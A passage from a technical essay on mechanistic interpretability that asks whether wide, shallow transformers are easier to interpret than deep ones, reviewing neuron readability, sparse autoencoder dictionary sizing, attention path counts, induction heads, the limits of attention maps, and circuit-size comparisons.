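Researchers have long doubted that single neurons are worth studying. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the paper's own one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

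In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this picture was mostly wrong. It treats positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says the percentage depends on the thresholds and warns against reading it too precisely. The one-layer model in the 2023 paper had only 512 neurons, but the difference in neuron count may not explain the different results, because the tools, the definition of a job and the treatment of weak activations also changed.

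Cammarata's image networks are more informative about width. They varied 300-fold in size and were broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated things. Larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If this also holds for transformers at equal size, narrowing a layer would make its neurons less specific but not less readable. However, these image networks varied in size, and Cammarata's essay is an informal discussion of a working hypothesis.

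In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts: the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. If small models behave similarly, a researcher could use one set of output concepts for all 32 layers of a deep, narrow model, which would make its larger number of neurons less work to interpret.

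*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons can be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested sparsity by deleting the weakest activations for each token. One model it tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs (experts). Deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than their others.

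That figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That number also rose in the other three dense families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

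The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers with 2,048 neurons each, and the largest has 62 layers with 21,504 each. The number of neurons needed per layer therefore rose from about 780 to about 4,600. The total number needed rose about 20-fold, while the residual stream became only 8.4 times as wide, growing from 640 to 5,376 dimensions. The larger model seems to use its extra room to do more at once rather than to give the same few features more space. Depth and total size also grew, so a model made wider at a fixed total size might behave differently.

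Both sides could be right, because a neuron can have a clear role even if the model uses hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict a single token. If most neurons are already readable in both shapes, width can't raise the readable share by much. It could still affect how specific each neuron is and how many neurons a person has to examine.

### Models designed to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They then removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance on a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task.

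The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar loss. At a given size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models had smaller circuits at the same loss, although keeping circuits simple became difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. So increasing a model's size can help interpretability when its connections are restricted. But the finding is about total size, so it doesn't show whether extra width or extra depth would work better. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with similar abilities.

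In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had each expert read the whole residual stream but write only to its own coordinate. In a standard mixture of experts, the chosen experts all add to the same d dimensions of the stream. Every layer in their design has 768 experts with eight neurons each, and a router picks 38 experts for each token. "Wide" refers to the side-by-side arrangement of the experts. All the models they compared have 19 layers and a 768-dimensional stream.

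They scored the coordinates of each MLP's output, not its hidden neurons. For each coordinate, a language model read the 20 passages with the strongest activations and wrote a description. It then rated how well the description fitted the next 20 passages, which gave a raw score r between 0 and 1. A vague description can score well on almost anything, so they also tested each coordinate with a description written for another one, which gave a score q. Their final measure is

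specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

It is 0 if the right description does no better than the wrong one, and 1 if the right description fits perfectly.

| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Raw score | Score with wrong description | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
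| Wide experts | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard mixture of experts had the highest raw score but the lowest specificity, because its descriptions fitted other coordinates nearly as well. Randomly rotating the coordinates made no difference in the dense model, as we would expect if the stream has no natural axes. The wide experts lost most of their advantage after rotation, so their readability comes from the particular coordinates the design assigns to each expert.

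The wide experts used about the same compute per token as the dense model and had a loss 0.035 lower, but they had more than twice as many parameters. Their loss was 0.197 higher than that of the standard mixture of experts, which had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more compute. Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each kind for the loss comparison but scored only one of each for readability.

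They also tried the three designs on a small task in which one of 32 hidden causes determines both the input and the output. All three predicted equally well, and both kinds of expert model chose experts according to the cause. Only the wide experts kept the information about different causes mostly in separate coordinates. As in the language models, changing the restriction on writing made a model easier to read without widening its stream, which weakens the case for width alone.

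### Scoring neurons in models of different shapes

Automated descriptions make it practical to score thousands of neurons, but an average over a whole model can be misleading when models differ in depth. First-layer neurons often respond to particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. If 80% of neurons in the first layer and 50% in every later layer were readable, whatever the model's shape, a two-layer model would average 65% and a 32-layer model 51%, although corresponding layers would be equally readable. The deep model would still have more readable neurons in total, about 8,300 against 2,700. Reporting the score for each layer avoids being misled by either the average or the total.

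The wrong-description control also needs care, because Mankash and colleagues took the wrong description from the same layer of the same model. If a wide layer has many neurons for closely related things, such as different kinds of car, a neighbour's description may fit by accident and lower the score. A narrow layer might instead have one neuron for all vehicles, with a description that may be vaguer but easier to tell apart from the others. Testing both models with a common set of wrong descriptions, as well as each layer's own, would show how much this matters.

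Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more strictly. A second model used each description to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and then to simulate its activation token by token. They replaced the real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much this repaired the damage caused by deleting the neuron. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of what was possible. The second model was 95% accurate at predicting whether the neuron would fire, but it only had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. That is fairly easy compared with ruling out passages on similar topics that don't activate it.

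A comparison of deep and wide models should allow the same number of patterns in each neuron's description. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's strongest activations into several patterns and revises the description of each. In three language models, this predicted activations better than methods that write a single description in one pass. But a list of five unrelated patterns can predict a neuron's activations accurately without making the neuron simple to understand. An experimenter could allow one pattern, then two, then three, and compare how quickly the prediction scores improve in each model.

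A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can also miss what the neuron does. The automated description of the "John" neuron did not mention John, because it covered only when the neuron fired. Describing outputs as well would take more work, but it might matter a lot in a very shallow model, where half or more of the layers are close to the output.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features that do not correspond to single neurons. It converts a layer's vector into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector by adding up the features' directions, each weighted by its value. Its dictionary size is the number of features it has.

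Results for sparse autoencoder features can differ from those for the original coordinates. In the dense model of Mankash and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder raised specificity from 0.375 to 0.489, but in the wide-expert model it raised specificity only from 0.523 to 0.556. The gap between the models therefore shrank by more than half. A difference between two model shapes could shrink in the same way if one of them has clear features that are spread over several neurons.

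Researchers often set the dictionary size as a multiple of the layer's width. Mankash and colleagues used 16 times the width. This is reasonable when every model has the same width, but it gives models of different widths different numbers of features.

| Model | Features per layer at 16 times the width | Features in all layers | Multiple needed for 8,192 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 512 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 16 |
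| 8 layers, width 256 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 32 layers, width 128 | 2,048 | 65,536 | 64 |

A larger dictionary usually reconstructs the layer better, and it can split a broad feature, such as numbers, into narrower ones, such as dates and prices, which are often easier to describe. The usual rule therefore favours the wide model when single layers are compared, but the deep model when readable features are counted across the whole model. Either result could appear even if the two models represented the same things.

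Using 8,192 features for every layer removes that advantage, but the narrow layer will usually still be easier to reconstruct if the same number of features may be active at a time. The 38 active features in the experiments of Mankash and colleagues, for example, equal 30% of the number of dimensions at width 128 but only 7% at width 512. Making the reconstructions equally accurate would require a different number of active features or a different dictionary size at each width.

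An experimenter can choose the dictionary size and the number of active features, but the reconstruction error depends on both. A practical approach is to train several autoencoders on each layer, with the same range of dictionary sizes and numbers of active features. The experimenter can then look for pairs that nearly match on all three quantities, or compare readability at equal reconstruction error across the whole range. If the wide model's features are more readable only when its dictionary is larger, dictionary size is a more likely explanation than width.

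Reconstruction error is hard to compare across model shapes. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Converting each increase into lost compute would help when two shapes start from different losses, but it requires a reliable scaling curve for each shape.

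Depth also complicates the comparison, because replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction affects half the layers of a two-layer model but only one layer of a 32-layer model. Replacing every layer's activations would be fairer, but the deeper model would then accumulate errors from 32 autoencoders.

Finally, common summary scores for sparse autoencoders often fail to separate features a model has learned from patterns already in its input. Training autoencoders with the same settings on an untrained copy of each model gives a baseline for each shape. If the wide model's features also look more readable before training, its layers may just suit the autoencoder better.

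## Tracing a prediction through few or many layers

Even if every head and neuron in a model had a clear role, researchers would still have to work out how they combine to produce a prediction. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with depth, so shallow models are likely to be easier to follow.

### Counting the paths

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that have attention but no MLPs. If we hold each head's attention pattern on a given text fixed, the scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens, leaving aside normalisation. At each layer, information can pass through any of the H heads or skip them all by staying in the residual stream. That makes H + 1 routes per layer and (H + 1)^L paths through L layers.

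A single layer of 48 heads has 49 paths, while the same heads arranged in six layers of eight have 9⁶, or 531,441.

| Layers | Heads per layer | All paths | Paths through at most one head | Paths through at most two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 24 | 625 | 49 | 625 |
| 3 | 16 | 4,913 | 49 | 817 |
| 6 | 8 | 531,441 | 49 | 1,009 |

Almost all of the six-layer model's paths go through three or more heads. If those paths had no effect, only 1,009 would be left to check. If two-head paths had no effect either, 49 would be left, the same number as in the wide model.

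Long paths may well be weak. Each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so a later head may read little of what an earlier one wrote. But many weak paths can add up. If each head on a path multiplies the signal by 0.01 and all the paths push in the same direction, the 960 two-head paths in the six-layer model contribute a fifth as much as the 48 single-head paths. If each head multiplies the signal by 0.1 instead, the two-head paths contribute twice as much as the single-head ones.

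Elhage and colleagues measured the combined effect of paths through two heads in a two-layer model. They ran the model and saved its attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed and saved each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, which left only the direct path from input to output. In a third run, they added the saved outputs to the stream in place of the heads' new ones, which allowed paths through one head but not two. They compared the losses and found that two-head paths made little difference, but they suspect that such paths matter more in larger models.

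Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out part of the computation, because in a deep model the patterns depend on earlier layers. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query and a key. In the first layer, each of these comes from a single token's embedding. In the second of two 24-head layers, each has 25 parts, so the score is a sum of 625 products. In the last of six eight-head layers, each has 59,049 parts, and the score is a sum of about 3.5 billion products. Most of those products may be negligible too, but the experiment with fixed patterns does not test whether they are.

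MLPs make tracing harder still, because their nonlinear function prevents this kind of expansion. The problem is manageable in a one-layer transformer, where each neuron's input is still a sum over the direct path and the heads, and the neuron changes each token's score by a fixed multiple of its activation. In a deeper model, neurons also feed neurons in later layers. The strength of the direct connection between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier one's output weights and the later one's input weights. Among the models matched earlier at 6.29 million weights, the two-layer model has about 4.2 million such connections and the 32-layer one has about 130 million.

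### What a second layer adds

A one-layer attention-only model can predict the next token from the current token alone, for example by giving "Obama" a high score after "Barack". Its attention heads add rules that also involve an earlier token. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind". Elhage and colleagues could read such rules directly from the weights.

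The rules also explain some odd mistakes. A head's weights determine where it attends separately from what it copies, so a head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

However, the full set of rules is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects on the output has 2.5 billion entries, and the table of where it attends is just as large. Elhage and colleagues compare making sense of these tables to understanding a large database. The method is clear, but the tables are far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

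With a second layer, a model can form induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. For example, a story might mention "Mia Lopez" and later reach "Mia" again. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector at "Lopez" records that "Mia" came before. The induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend from the later "Mia" to "Lopez", and raises the score of "Lopez" as the next token.

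A one-layer model lacks this first step, so when a head compares "Mia" with "Lopez", the vector at "Lopez" contains nothing about its neighbour. The model's heads can only copy earlier tokens that tend to follow "Mia" in the training data. Induction heads don't need such statistics, and they worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens. Induction is the one-hop case of the k-hop task described earlier, for which the formula also gives two layers.

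A deeper model can be easier to describe, despite having more paths, if its layers implement a general rule. The two-layer model's induction heads follow a rule that can be stated in one sentence and applies to any token. The one-layer model's closest equivalent is a huge table of separate associations.

Finding the connections between heads is error-prone even with two layers. Elhage and colleagues' first diagram showed the induction heads relying on a single first-layer head, but they later found a bug in the software that measured these connections. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

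### The case for one wide layer

In their 2022 study of wide attention, Brown and colleagues claimed that wide, shallow transformers are more interpretable. They trained text classifiers from scratch with the four arrangements of 48 heads in the table above. For the longest texts, they used 16 heads in one, two or four layers. The four tasks were judging film reviews from words, judging them from bytes, evaluating nested operations on lists (ListOps), and matching related research papers. They trained every combination of arrangement, task and attention type three times.

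The wide, single-layer models were on average 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the deep models. This advantage came entirely from ListOps, where it was 1.5 points; on the other three tasks, they were slightly less accurate on average. Nearly half of the ListOps advantage came from one type of attention, for which the deep model's results varied widely between runs.

ListOps is also the task that most obviously requires a chain of steps, but no model averaged more than 38% on it, so the result doesn't show that one layer can carry out such a chain. Another experiment in the paper suggests that these models needed little interaction between heads to perform as they did on the tasks. With standard attention, a single layer of eight heads scored within about three points of the six-layer model on both film-review tasks and 1.2 points higher on ListOps.

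Brown and colleagues offer the two attention maps described earlier as evidence of interpretability, but both came from the wide model. They show no maps from a deep model and report no measure of interpretability for either shape. They also did not check whether changing a heavily attended word would change the prediction.

Eldan and Li provide somewhat richer evidence from their one-layer model, although they examined its heads on only one short passage, in which Lucy and Tom go to the park to look for a banana. Three heads showed recognisable patterns. In one, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", in another they attended to "park", and in the third most words attended to the two children's names.

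But a map can also mislead. In the first of those heads, the word "the" in "the park" attended to "banana", but the model still wrote "park" next, so someone who saw only that head would have predicted the wrong word.

The one-layer model was also less capable. GPT-4 gave it 6.09 out of ten for following instructions, compared with 8.34 for the four-layer model with the same number of weights in its layers. If a shallow model is easier to trace partly because it does less, we can infer little from its readable heads about how interpretable a better model of the same size would be.

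### What an attention map leaves out

An attention weight does not show how much a token's information changes the output. When no token is relevant, a head may attend to a default token, often the first, and copy almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the size of the vector the head would copy.

In later layers, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens. The induction head in the example attends to "Lopez" because "Mia" comes before it, but the head's attention map does not show this reason. The first-layer head that makes this possible seems only to attend to the previous token, so its map does not show its role either.

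Chen and colleagues compared attention maps with interventions on their number sequences. Some heads attended to values that the rule did not require, including one that attended to the value four places before the one it had to predict, although the rule uses only the last two. Yet in the test described earlier, with six random values before two that followed a rule, all five models still predicted the next value correctly at least 98% of the time. The models had one or two layers, so this mismatch between attention and predictions was not limited to deeper models.

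The earlier values had some effect. In the test that varied only the fifth value, one model's accuracy fell as low as 91.6%. The first test shows only that the models did not need a valid early sequence, not that they ignored it.

In another version of the task, the input stated which rule to apply at each step. The researchers replaced all the values with random ones and checked whether models still applied the stated rule to the last two values. All four models trained on complete sequences always did, as did two of the four trained with some values missing. The other two did so 64% and 80% of the time. The attention maps showed weight on earlier tokens after both kinds of training, so the maps could not show which models depended on those tokens.

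Attention maps can still help researchers choose what to test. Chen and colleagues first used attention to list the positions that might matter, then recovered their models' formulas for missing values.

### Many patterns for one task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* points to a more basic problem. In its bracket experiments, models that solved the same task had very different attention patterns. The models read strings of two types of bracket, nested up to four deep, and had to predict the closing bracket. After "[", for example, the right answer is "]". An intuitive method is to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

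The models had two layers with one head each. All were at least 97% accurate, but most did not learn the intuitive pattern. The researchers trained 40 copies from different random starting weights and compared their second-layer attention patterns on one string, using the sum of squared differences between each pair. The average was 2.20 with information about token positions and 2.27 without it. Random patterns would give 2.85, so the trained models' patterns had little in common.

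The paper also explains why so many patterns work. If the first layer labels each bracket with its type and nesting depth, the second layer can add up the brackets' vectors so that each matched pair cancels out. The MLP can then work out the answer from the unmatched brackets that remain. Many attention patterns allow this cancellation, including one that attends equally to everything. The proof for equal attention uses an unusually powerful six-layer MLP, but trained models with attention fixed to be equal were also more than 99% accurate.

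Inspecting weights instead of attention does not necessarily help. The paper proves that two transformers can compute different functions even when a chosen weight matrix is identical in both. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such pairs.

The average difference between attention patterns fell from over 2 to 0.24 when the researchers restricted the models by fixing the first layer to output only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Other choices for that first layer still led to different patterns. The experiments did not compare deep models with wide ones, so they don't show whether more layers make attention patterns less consistent.

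### Fewer interactions to check

Defenders of shallow models can accept all this and still argue that these models leave much less work for a researcher who distrusts attention maps and wants to test every link between heads. In a model with six layers of eight heads, there are 960 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head can affect the later one's query, its key or the information it copies, which makes 2,880 possible links. A single layer of 48 heads has no such links, because all the heads read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

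This advantage has limits. The MLP that follows a layer's heads can still combine their outputs, and in a wide model it can do so in complicated ways. The one-layer model that learned two number rules had only four heads, yet Chen and colleagues could not explain how it applied both. The advantage also matters only for tasks that the shallow model can do, and a model without links between heads cannot do a task that needs an induction head.

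### Comparing circuits

A fairer test would compare circuits to measure how much of each model a particular task needs, as the work on weight-sparse transformers did. If the wide model needs 20 components to continue a repeated sequence and the deep one needs 60, the wide model's computation is probably easier to follow, provided the components are similar in size and complexity.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used circuit size to compare activation functions. The new functions produced circuits of 26 to 36 components, compared with 53 for the baseline, in models with the same width, data, training schedule and final quality. The paper's ReLU models were even more readable but less accurate, which is why it matters to compare models of equal quality. A comparison of depth and width could use the same approach.

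Some pairs of models nearly match in both size and loss. *The Depth Delusion* reports a loss of 3.543 for a model with eight layers of width 512 and 3.542 for one with two layers of width 1,024. Each has 25.2 million weights in its layers. If each head had 64 dimensions, the first model would have about 43 million attention paths and the second would have 289, so this would be a good pair for testing whether path counts predict circuit size. However, the wide model has about 52 million more embedding parameters, and each loss comes from a single run. The models would also need to be equally good at the task chosen for the test.

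The result would depend on what the experimenter counts. A 64-dimensional head has about 131,000 weights at width 512 but 33,000 at width 128, so counting heads would favour the wide model. Counting weights and connections as well would show whether that advantage is real. The choice of what to count can affect the result more than the difference between models does. In *Through the Looking Glass*, one way of counting components gave results that differed from those of the other two by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

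Nobody can check every possible circuit, since 48 heads alone have about 281 trillion subsets. A search may not find the smallest circuit, and a given search method may work better on one shape than the other, so the experimenter should try several methods on both models with the same amount of compute. Plotting circuit size against the share of performance the circuit preserves would also help, because one model may need few components for 90% of its performance but far more for 99%. The experimenter should repeat all this on several training runs because, as the bracket experiments suggest, each run may learn a different circuit.

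A small circuit can still be hard to understand. To test how well people understand each model's circuit, the experimenter could give them a description of it and ask them to predict the effect of editing one of its components. If the models have equal loss and people have equal time to study each circuit, better predictions for the wide model would be much stronger evidence than an attention map that its circuit is easier to understand.
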